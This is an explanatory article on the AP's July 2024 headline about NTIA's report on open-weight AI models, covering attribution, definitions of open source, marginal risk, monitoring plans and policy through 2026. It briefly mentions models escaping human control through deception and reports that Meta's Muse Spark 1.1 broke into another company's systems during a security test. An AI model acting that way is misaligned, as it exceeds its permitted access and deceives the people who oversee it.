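# The AP headline "White House says no need to restrict 'open-source' AI" and the 2024 NTIA report

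## The report, the AP story and whether the White House was speaking

On 30 July 2024, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories other outlets reprint, published an article headlined *White House says no need to restrict ‘open-source’ artificial intelligence — at least for now*. It covered a report on artificial intelligence (AI) that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the same day. NTIA is the agency in the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The reporter, Matt O'Brien, began by writing that the White House was "coming out in favor" of open-source AI and "arguing in a report Tuesday" that there was no need at that point to restrict companies from making key components of powerful AI systems widely available.

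The AP story's headline and first sentence both attribute the report's position to the White House, but NTIA wrote the report as advice to the president. Whether the AP's wording was fair shorthand depends on how far an agency's advice can be taken as the president's own view.

### Weights and dual-use models

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. What comes out depends on a long series of numbers inside the model, called its weights, and developers arrive at those numbers by training the model on a great many examples. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. It can also post the weights on the internet. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and the code. (The AP's term, "open-source",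 has a stricter meaning among programmers.)

NTIA explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report behind the AP story, that once a developer posts a model's weights, outsiders can retrain the model for good or bad purposes and remove its safeguards. They can also run it on their own machines, which lets a hospital keep patient data to itself but makes misuse harder to spot. The developer cannot withdraw the file from people who already have it. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A government that wants to restrict weights therefore has to act before a developer releases them, which is why the question came up while most of the feared harms were still hypothetical.

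NTIA's assignment covered only open-weight models that qualify as "dual-use foundation models", a term defined in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (which include the weights), and works across a wide range of tasks. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with such abilities counts even if its developer has added safeguards against their use.

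Few models met that description when NTIA began. Travis Hall, the NTIA official who oversaw the work, told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the agency was looking at "a very, very small subset of the models" (CSIS transcript, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, 2024).

### From the executive order to publication

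Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it two days later. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and to send the president a report on their benefits, risks and implications, with policy and regulatory recommendations. The Secretary was to act through Alan Davidson, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information, who ran NTIA, and in consultation with the Secretary of State. For the report, the Secretary also had to consult the heads of other relevant agencies.

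NTIA (2024) announced a request for comment on 21 February 2024. Five days later it published the formal notice in the Federal Register (2024), set a deadline of 27 March, and told respondents that it would use their answers "to submit a report to the President". It received 332 comments and held two public events. At the CSIS event on 21 March, Davidson called the task a "homework assignment" from the executive order and said he looked forward to delivering policy recommendations "to the president, to the country".

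The president's staff received the report before it was published. On Friday 26 July, the last of the 270 days, an NTIA spokesperson told the trade publication FedScoop that the report "has been delivered to the White House" and that the agency expected to publish its findings the following week. The remark appeared in FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*, a longer story about other work under the order. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* gives the same timing, and its headline also describes the report as going to the White House. NTIA published the report on Tuesday 30 July.

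### The case for and against "White House says"

In Washington, "the White House" usually means the president and the president's staff, while "the administration" also includes the Commerce Department and its agencies. By that usage, the AP's headline attributes the report to the White House, which received it, rather than to the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that wrote it.

The White House's own descriptions support this reading. In a fact sheet of 26 July listing what federal agencies had done under the order, the White House said they had prepared, and would soon release, a report on models with widely available weights. It called this "The Department of Commerce's report" and mentioned the hundreds of public comments that informed it, but did not say what the report recommended. That omission proves little by itself, since the report was not yet public.

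The second fact sheet is better evidence. On 30 October 2024, a year after Biden signed the order and three months after NTIA published, the White House put out a longer list. Its staff could have written that the president agreed with NTIA, or at least told readers what NTIA had advised. Instead, they reused the July entry almost word for word, with "released" in place of "prepared and will soon release", and again attributed the report to the Department of Commerce. They did explain the substance of several neighbouring entries. For instance, they wrote that a policy from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to put concrete safeguards in place when their use of AI could affect people's rights or safety.

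There is also a real case for attributing the report's position to the White House. NTIA is part of the executive branch, which the president heads. The president commissioned the report, set its deadline and told Commerce whom to consult. White House staff had the text at least four days before publication, which suggests that nobody there objected strongly enough to stop it. The October fact sheet also lists the report among the administration's "most significant accomplishments", so the White House was content to take credit for the report's existence.

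The best support for the AP is a statement by Gina Raimondo, Biden's Secretary of Commerce, in the 30 July press release from NTIA (2024). She began by saying that the administration was "pulling every lever" to gain the benefits of AI while limiting its risks, then described the report as a "roadmap" that embraced openness. A reporter reading the release could reasonably conclude that the Biden administration was taking a side. But Raimondo also described the report as "recommending how the U.S. government can prepare" for later challenges, and she was speaking as the head of the department that had produced it.

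A statement from the president or the president's staff that the White House accepted NTIA's advice would settle the matter, but no such public statement is known. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, had an opportunity to make one on 9 December 2024, in a long interview about the administration's record. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he discusses the executive order, the national security memorandum on AI, export controls on chips, energy supply and the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department. He mentions neither the NTIA report nor open weights, but his interviewer did not ask about them, so the omission does not mean that he disagreed with the report. His remark that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI" is consistent with NTIA's advice, but it concerns AI policy in general and does not endorse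 that advice.

The nearest thing to a White House statement on open weights came in the administration's last week. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet of 13 January on a new export rule, says the rule "does not in any way inhibit" the publication of weights for open-weight models. The White House was declining, in its own name, to restrict open weights, but this was five and a half months after the AP's story, and the fact sheet described only what one rule covered.

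### An attribution with a history

The AP had used the same shorthand in February. On the day NTIA announced its request for comment, the AP sent out a story that survives in The Independent as *White House wades into debate on 'open' versus 'closed' artificial intelligence systems*. Its second paragraph begins, "The White House said Wednesday it is seeking public comment". NTIA appears several paragraphs later, in a sentence saying it "is also opening a 30-day comment period". NTIA ran the only inquiry, but the word "also" suggests there were two, one at the White House and one at Commerce.

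Other newsrooms also attributed NTIA's work to the White House. Bloomberg Law ran the headline *White House Seeks Comments on the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2024), but the story's first sentence refers to the Biden administration and its third paragraph attributes the request to NTIA. Scripps News' *The White House wants feedback on keeping AI private or open-source* referred to "the White House's fact-gathering" in the story itself, though it ends by explaining that the Commerce Department would present its recommendations to the president. In July the technology site ZDNet wrote that the White House "realizes" what NTIA had found, and Slashdot ran a summary of the article as *A New White House Report Embraces Open-Source AI*.

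Others used more exact wording on both occasions. In February FedScoop wrote that NTIA was opening a request for comment, and in July the advocacy group Public Knowledge described a report that "makes recommendations to the White House". The difference seems to follow the audience. FedScoop and Nextgov write for people who work in or with the federal government and know what NTIA is, while the AP writes for readers of local newspapers and television websites, most of whom have never heard of it. "White House" is short and familiar, so the habit is easy to understand, even though the attribution is inexact. The pattern predates the report, which suggests that the AP's wording in July owed more to house style than to anything the White House had said that week.

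O'Brien's article itself gives an attentive reader most of what is needed to put the headline right. The second paragraph quotes Davidson and identifies him as an assistant secretary of the Commerce Department. The third explains that Biden gave the department until July to "come back with recommendations". The seventh names NTIA and Davidson's position as its administrator, and the one after that refers to "the NTIA's report". The only official whom O'Brien (2024), in *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, the copy on the PBS website, quotes by name is Davidson. Nobody from the White House speaks in the story. (Compare Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*, from 2026, where the speakers are an unnamed senior White House official and the National Cyber Director.)

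### Recommendation, position and decision

The phrase "White House says" also leaves unclear whether the report was a recommendation, an administration position or a binding decision. A recommendation is advice to someone with authority about what they should do. An administration position is a view that the president, or someone entitled to speak for the president, has declared to be the government's. A binding decision is a statute, regulation or order that changes what people or companies may or must do.

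NTIA presented its report as a set of recommendations throughout. The executive summary uses the words "We recommend that the government", and on its website NTIA (2024) described the advice as "policy recommendations". NTIA advised the government to "refrain from restricting the availability of open model weights for currently available systems", but also to monitor the risks and be ready to act on them later. The report did not change the law or create a rule that a future president would have to repeal before imposing restrictions. Companies that could lawfully post their models' weights before its publication could still do so afterwards on the same terms.

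In an interview on the day of publication, reported in Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), Davidson called the approach "monitor, but not mandate". Asked whether companies would have to hand over information for the monitoring, he said the report did not necessarily contain requirements or mandates, but that the government might eventually need requirements. He listed the next steps as explaining the report to interested parties, getting industry engaged, talking to other countries and briefing Congress, and did not mention a decision awaiting the president.

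Axios' *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024), also from 30 July, opens by claiming that the administration "is instructing the government not to restrict" large open-source models. Two sentences later it calls the same thing a "policy recommendation". The second description is right, because NTIA can advise the president and publish its advice, but the report gave no instructions to other departments. The AP's "says" is fairly mild by comparison, since it presents the advice as a declared view rather than an order.

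It is harder to say whether the report also amounted to an administration position. A cabinet secretary presented it in the administration's name, nobody in the White House is known to have contradicted it, and the January 2025 export rule was consistent with it. For those reasons, the AP could defensibly have used "Biden administration" in its headline, although an administration can publish an agency's advice without committing to follow it.

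The NTIA report and the January rule both came from the Commerce Department, but only the rule was written to be binding. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an interim final rule, which an agency puts in place while still inviting comment. According to the Federal Register notice, it added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. Companies sending such weights abroad would have had to comply with a set of export controls and exceptions. DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the rule's future was uncertain under President Trump, who had already repealed the executive order that commissioned the NTIA report.

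## Open weights and open-source AI

The AP's headline uses the term "open-source" AI, which does not appear in NTIA's press release or in the fact sheet it issued with the report. The fact sheet refers to "open-weight" models and "open AI models", and the press release refers to "open models". In its strict sense, open-source AI requires a developer to publish much more than a model's weights. The report also covered only large models, which the headline does not indicate.

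### What a developer can release

NTIA described openness as a spectrum, because a developer can publish some parts of a model and keep others private. The main parts are:

- the weights;
- the code, which includes separate programs for preparing the data, training the model and running it;
- the data on which the developer trained the model or later fine-tuned it;
- the documentation, such as a "model card" that sets out intended uses and test results, or a data sheet that explains how the developer assembled the training data;
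- the licence, which may allow any use or may forbid certain uses and limit redistribution. NTIA notes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce.

Developers can also vary who gets access and when. Some give the weights only to vetted researchers, and others release a model in stages so that problems have time to appear. A company can publish a base model and build a closed consumer product on top of it.

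When NTIA asked for public comment in February 2024, it wrote in the Federal Register that "openness" and "wide availability" were terms "without clear definition or consensus". It asked whether a model should count as widely available once a certain number of people or organisations had it, and suggested 10,000 or a million as possible thresholds. The final report sets no such number and treats a model as widely available if its weights are public, whatever the licence.

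NTIA warned that public weights might do little for competition if a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. It also said the benefits would probably be greater where developers released other parts too, such as the training data. But its advice was about weights because the executive order's questions were about them.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

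For ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition requires developers to supply the source code in the form that a programmer would use to change it, and forbids them to discriminate against particular users or kinds of use. This definition does not fit AI neatly, because nobody writes a model's weights by hand. The Open Source Initiative (2024) therefore drew up a separate Open Source AI Definition. It released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, three months after the AP's story, so O'Brien could not have checked the headline against it.

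Under the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition, anyone must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Developers have to provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the OSI calls "data information". The same conditions apply to a developer who publishes only a model or only its weights, so "open-source weights", in the OSI's usage, must come with the data information and the code used to produce them.

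The definition requires a developer to give enough information about its training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. It must also list the publicly available data and the data that third parties supply, and say where to get each. The definition does not require the developer to release the data itself, and the technology news site BigDATAwire (2024) reported this on the day the definition came out.

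The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers must share any training data that they can legally copy and redistribute. They must also say where to obtain data that others can inspect online or buy. For data that nobody may share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough.

The same document acknowledges that some people wanted full access to all training data, arguing that outsiders otherwise cannot reproduce a system or properly check its security. The OSI replied that this would limit open-source AI to the few fields where all the data is open and rule it out in medicine. Even the OSI's more lenient position is far stricter than NTIA's test, which requires only that the weights be public.

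### The report's size threshold

The size limit came from the executive order's phrase "tens of billions of parameters". NTIA set it at 10 billion and treated smaller models as out of scope.

NTIA called the report's 10-billion-parameter minimum a limitation because many capable open-weight models are smaller. Parameter count can be a poor guide to capability, especially for models that generate images or video, and improvements in design and training let newer small models match older, larger ones. The minimum also excluded every open-weight text-to-image model available at the time, according to NTIA.

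NTIA's advice on whether to restrict weights was about the large models, but its report also covered the smaller ones. NTIA extrapolated from them in its chapter on harms to society, and it argued that sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale" belonged in the discussion.

A large model also had to meet the order's test of dangerous abilities, which NTIA seems to have applied loosely. The agency called Mistral's Mixtral 8x7b a dual-use foundation model and counted Llama 2 among Meta's "open foundation models", even though it found that no existing model gave would-be weapon makers more help than they could find on the internet.

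### Three models compared

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA published its report. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its quality is comparable to GPT-4, a closed OpenAI model. The weights are public, but Meta's licence requires every user to follow its Acceptable Use Policy. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.

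In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objects that the Llama 3 licences discriminate against some users and restrict fields of use. It adds that the licences already fail the older definition for software, so the new AI definition isn't needed to rule them out. Llama 3.1 also falls short on data. The OSI would require a list of data sources, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the origin of the text only as "a variety of data sources", much of it from the web. The paper does describe the filtering in detail and gives the final mix (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and multilingual text). The 405-billion-parameter model is therefore not open source in the strict sense, but the report covers it because its weights are public and it is far above the size threshold.

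*OLMo* (2024) describes the first language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. The institute released the model's training data and the code for training and evaluation, as well as the weights. When volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's draft definition on existing models, OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed, though the Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) shows that the institute followed the same policy for OLMo 2, including a model with 32 billion parameters.

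Its successor, Olmo 3, also has a 32-billion-parameter version. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call the model "fully-open" and contrast it with "open-weight" models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3. They released the data, the code, the training logs and the intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can trace its reasoning back to the text it learned from. But rebuilding it would be expensive. They estimate that the main training run took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent.

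Olmo 3 is very probably open source in the strict sense, since the first OLMo passed the OSI's test. It appeared more than a year after NTIA's report, but the 32-billion-parameter version would have been large enough for the report to cover, and it would probably have met the danger test too, since NTIA read that test loosely. The 7-billion-parameter version, which the institute released just as fully, would have been too small.

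Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from written descriptions, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the threshold, so it is outside the report's scope. NTIA still calls it "an open model" and discusses it as a source of harm, because people can use it to create sexual images of children and its training data turned out to include such material. Its licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, lets anyone download and adapt the weights but forbids a list of harmful uses. The OSI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, so the model is open source only in the loose sense.

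| Model | Parameters | Open source in the strict sense? | Within the report's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | No | No |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | Very probably | Yes, had it existed |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | Very probably | No |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 billion | No | No |

In its strict sense, the headline's term "open-source" is too narrow, because it excludes Meta's largest model, which was among the models that NTIA's advice most plainly concerned. The term is also too broad, because it covers models of any size, including small ones such as Olmo 3 7B, which is open-source in the strict sense, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is open-source in the loose sense.

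### Was "open-source" a fair choice?

The Associated Press used the term "open-source" with care. Its headline puts the term in quotation marks, which signal that the word is in some way contested, although the copy on the PBS website omits them. Most copies of the story, including the one in Newsday, explain that open-source AI "involves more than just code" and that computer scientists define it differently depending on which components are public and whether use is restricted. This is a fair one-sentence summary of NTIA's spectrum. The story then quotes the phrase "widely available weights" and explains what weights are.

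Axios used the term in the same way when it introduced its interview with Davidson, writing that NTIA had decided "open source AI models should be embraced". The report's own wording is also inconsistent. NTIA refers to "investing in open source models" in a passage on competition, and warns elsewhere that some countries might restrict "open-source systems".

Davidson, the head of NTIA, made the comparison with software himself. He told Axios that people had come to see open-source software as safer because many people could look at it, understand it and help find bugs, and said of AI, "There's an analog here". Since he explained the report in these terms, a reporter could reasonably do the same.

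The comparison is weaker for weights alone, however. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that no one can read that way. Outsiders can still test and retrain an open-weight model, and NTIA considered access to the weights necessary for most useful testing but not sufficient for more exhaustive testing. It also said that data and source code were critical to holding developers accountable. Davidson's argument therefore applies better to a release like Olmo 3 than to one like Llama 3.1.

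Bloomberg Law had used a more exact term in its February headline, "Open-Weight AI Models." But "open-weight" would have meant little to most newspaper readers in July 2024, and the AP would have had to explain it. A year after the AP's story, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan included a section on encouraging "Open Source" and "Open Weight" AI, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes.

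The confusion over licences and training data does little harm to someone trying to follow policy. NTIA advised against restricting the weights of large models, whatever their licence, so a reader who took "open-source AI" to mean models like Meta's Llama would have understood the advice correctly. The story encourages that reading by naming Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as an advocate of the open approach. Only a reader who knew the stricter usage might have thought Llama was excluded.

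The missing size limit could mislead readers more seriously. The story refers to "powerful AI systems" but gives no threshold, so a reader could conclude that the government had examined every kind of open AI and found no need to restrict any of it. NTIA found that small open image generators had increased the risk of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, compared with closed models and older technology. Whether to restrict those generators was outside its assignment. A state legislator considering a bill on "nudifying" apps, who had seen only the headline, might have wrongly thought that the White House had advised against such a law.

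## What the report concluded about restrictions

The AP's headline fits NTIA's advice on large models, but it fits NTIA's finding about the evidence less well. NTIA advised that the government "should not restrict" the wide availability of these models' weights "at this time". It also found, in both its executive summary and its conclusion, that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

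O'Brien reported only the first half, quoting the words "current evidence is not sufficient" and applying them to the case for restrictions. The headline's "at least for now" partly makes up for this by indicating that the answer could change. The article also mentions that officials must keep monitoring the dangers. But "at least for now" doesn't convey how little NTIA thought anyone knew about the risks in 2024.

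### Not shown to be needed

"No need to restrict" can mean that nobody has shown that restrictions are needed, or that somebody has shown they are unnecessary. If no engineer has inspected a town's bridge for years, the town has no evidence that it should close the bridge, but it can't tell drivers that the bridge is sound. It could say that after a thorough inspection found no cracks.

NTIA wrote that models were changing too fast for it to conclude whether open ones posed more risks than benefits or the reverse, contrary to what the Indian news site Rediff reported. It could not say whether public weights helped cyber attackers more than defenders, or whether they advanced safety research more than they added to misuse. It had found that existing models offered no more help with weapons than the internet did, but it warned that earlier tests might not have covered every open model.

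NTIA favored openness by default while evidence was lacking. It wrote that limits on access would burden open-weight developers heavily and "should require significant evidence of risk". It said officials should consider such limits once the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefits, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy described as a relatively high standard. NTIA also argued that a ban would keep researchers from gathering evidence, because they learn about open models by working with them.

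### Marginal risk

NTIA counted only "marginal" risks and benefits, meaning those that public weights add to what already exists. It set three conditions:

1. The risk must differ in size between dual-use models with public weights and dual-use models without them.
2. It must be greater for dual-use models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the executive order's definition.
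3. It must come from future open-weight models, over and above those that developers have already released.

Phishing emails, for example, trick people into giving up their passwords. A model that writes convincing ones fails the first condition if a closed model supplies the same emails just as readily. It fails the second if a much smaller model does the job equally well, and the third if last year's open-weight models could already do it. NTIA applied the third condition mainly to proposals for restricting weights, since a restriction does little about files that people already have.

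The test stops a government from singling out open models for harms that are not unique to them, and most commenters on the idea accepted it. But the baseline rises with every release. If ten models in a row each added a little risk, officials who compared each with the one before might never see an increase large enough to justify acting. NTIA warned against the crudest form of this reasoning, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

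NTIA also conceded that risks that meet all three conditions are hard to assess, because most research concerns models that are already public. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after" developers had released the models. Developers can't take back weights once they are published, so late evidence is the most serious problem for NTIA's position, and its monitoring plan is largely an attempt to get around it.

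### The three options

NTIA compared three policies.

| Option | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the weights | Malicious users and rival countries would find it harder to adapt powerful models | Slower safety research; investment and talent might move abroad; other countries might publish anyway |
| Monitor, and build the capacity to respond | Gives the government time to hire staff and develop tests; allows measures aimed at particular risks | Costly for the government and for companies, especially small ones; forced disclosure could expose trade secrets |
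| Accept or promote openness | Lightest burden on developers; helps small businesses and academic researchers | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce risks; anyone could use a model with dangerous new abilities |

The first option included measures milder than a ban, such as export controls or a staged release in which the developer widened access while checking for problems. Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment would protect the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. NTIA added that a badly scoped rule could miss harms such as those from small image generators.

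NTIA chose the middle of its three options. *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a From the New World essay in favour of open models, remarked that it did so "in classic agency report style". The jibe is fair, although NTIA also borrowed from the other two options by keeping restrictions available for later and suggesting subsidies for open models in the meantime.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

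Under NTIA's plan, the government would do far more than the words "no need to restrict" suggest. It would standardise testing and auditing methods, run its own research and pay for outside research. It would also encourage audits of certain closed-weight models and, "where appropriate and where authority exists, require" them. NTIA included closed models in a report on open ones because it reasoned that closed models usually gain an ability first, so testing them gives warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

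NTIA also advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and to publish the test results as far as possible. It did not specify whether the testing would be required.

For each risk, officials would choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. An appendix illustrates this with a table for an invented case in which AI helps a lone person make a weapon. One indicator is how much training the person would need, from a doctorate down to none, and the other is how hard the materials are to buy. If the materials were heavily regulated and the model helped only people with advanced degrees, the government would do nothing. If the materials were still heavily regulated but the model enabled an average adult, the suggested response would be to restrict the weights of that class of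 model and access to similar closed models. NTIA offered the table only as an example and left the real thresholds to specialists.

The second step is to evaluate the evidence. NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. Officials would also need better measures than size. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the executive order's definition, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

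If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could, at the extreme, keep a model from the public altogether. It could also allow people to use the model on the developer's servers while forbidding publication of the weights, or order hosting platforms not to carry them. NTIA thought existing export-control law might authorize some of these restrictions, but it did not examine the legal question in detail. It expected that the best remedy would often be something other than restricting the model, such as better email filters or tighter control of dangerous materials.

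Among its recommendations, NTIA acknowledged that the US government could not yet monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively. The AP story omits this admission. Much of NTIA's advice was to build that capacity.

### NTIA's own publicity

Like the AP, NTIA simplified the report's conclusion in its press release, which is headlined "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". The first sentence describes the recommendations as "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring. The release mentions that restrictions might follow, but it omits the two-sided finding and NTIA's refusal to judge whether the benefits exceeded the risks.

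The fact sheet's title, "NTIA AI Report Calls for Monitoring, But Not Mandating Restrictions of Open AI Models", puts monitoring first, but its text begins with NTIA issuing recommendations "in support of making the key components of powerful AI models widely available". O'Brien's opening sentence closely follows that text, referring to "key components of their powerful AI systems". The most favourable wording in the story may therefore have come from NTIA's publicity, which a reporter on a deadline had good reason to trust.

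The fact sheet also leaves out the compulsory audits and the policymaking runway, and it changes the advice slightly. In the report, NTIA advised against restricting dual-use models "at this time", which covers any model a developer might release in the near future. In the fact sheet, it advised against restrictions "for currently available systems". Read literally, the fact sheet's wording is a weak commitment, because restrictions are most effective before a model is available.

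Supporters of the report repeated the half of its finding that the AP reported. Public Knowledge told its readers that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, though it also described the monitoring the report recommended.

### "Wait and see"

Richard Bird, chief security officer of the software security company Traceable AI, called the report "anticlimactic and a bit depressing" in Techopedia's *White House Says No Limits Needed for Open Source AI*. He described NTIA's strategy as "wait and see" and argued that making policy after bad things happen is poor governance.

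Davidson had answered this kind of objection on the day of publication. He told Axios that some people felt the risks were very high, but the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems "very precisely". That was why NTIA had chosen to "monitor, but not mandate". The report was stricter than that phrase suggests, because NTIA was willing to require audits.

Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave a fuller defence in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024). Venzke argued that the proposal was "more than 'wait and see'" because NTIA was proposing to build up the staff and methods for measuring harm, and added that the government could already enforce civil rights law against harmful uses of open models. The argument about staff and methods answers Bird only if the government does build that capacity, because a plan to monitor that nobody carries out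 is the same as waiting.

The stronger objection comes from people who supported the monitoring but thought it insufficient. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group, submitted *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) during the consultation. The comment called for better methods of predicting when highly capable AI would arrive and urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The case for such caution is that a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary but cannot withdraw weights that prove dangerous, an asymmetry NTIA itself described. NTIA's reply, in effect, was that closed models would give enough warning. That depends on how far ahead the warning comes and whether anyone in government is ready to act on it.

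### "For now", from 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025 but did not replace NTIA's advice with restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule for exempting published weights, which left most open development outside the controls, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further than NTIA by making it policy to encourage open models.

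By spring 2026 the White House was preparing to vet the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A June executive order set up voluntary government reviews before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls, the legal tool NTIA had mentioned, but against closed models. The department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the models off worldwide.

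Open models came under pressure in July, mainly because the best of them were Chinese. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). Semafor reported that a senior White House official told reporters further executive action on open-source models remained possible. American companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which defended open weights as continuing the tradition of open-source software. Anthropic did not sign. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but wanted stronger safety testing for both open and closed models.

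On 4 August, White House officials showed companies a review framework that covers only closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a clause stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. But people familiar with the meeting told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that officials were considering adding open models later. The government also had not decided on measures against Chinese models in particular. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists several it had considered, including a trade blacklist and liability for American companies that host the models.

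Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the exemption a mistake in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that broke into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should spare it the same scrutiny. Critics reply that such tests are pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too, and that a ban on models that failed could cover the hosting sites and cloud companies most people rely on. His position is close to that of NTIA, which advised the government in 2024 to decide which models should undergo testing before their weights became public.

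As far as public records show, no federal rule in early December 2026 stops an American developer from publishing a model's weights. The report's conclusion that restrictions were unnecessary "for now" has stood for more than two years, under presidents of both parties.

### Was the monitoring built?

Davidson had told Axios that the necessary capabilities "could be stood up fairly quickly", and that much of the data would come from the AI Safety Institute. In September 2024 the Commerce Department published proposed reporting requirements for the largest AI developers, which CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, traced to the executive order that Trump later revoked. The institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This was the kind of monitoring NTIA had in mind,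 though one evaluation is much less than a standing programme with thresholds for each risk.

The 2026 reviews of closed models could supply the early warning NTIA wanted, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials use them that way because the White House has kept the framework private. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still had no clear definition of which models the framework covers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same uncertainty in October, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details. The government may have undisclosed thresholds for open models, but nothing public resembles the system NTIA described. The government has therefore followed NTIA's advice against restrictions much more fully than its advice to monitor.

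Private researchers measure how long policymakers have before open models match closed ones. In 2024, NTIA expected this to happen "within months or years", and Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay. Recent estimates are at the short end of NTIA's range. The research group Epoch AI estimated the delay for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

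The two figures measure different abilities, so they do not show that the gap halved between October and December. Officials who test closed models before release would also get somewhat more notice than Raschka's figure implies. Even so, NTIA's inquiry took about nine months, so a government that began a similar one when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would probably finish after an open model had matched it. An American restriction might not prevent an open model from doing so. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, and a US ban on publishing weights would apply to Amazon but not to Moonshot.

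## How the story was republished and reworded

Many outlets reprint the AP's stories, so readers came across O'Brien's article in many places and under several headlines. An outlet can post everything on the AP's feed automatically, or an editor can choose a story, trim it and write a new headline. The AP also revises stories during the day, and an outlet that posted the first version may replace it or leave it up. Readers therefore can't tell from the byline alone who chose the headline or which version of the text they are reading.

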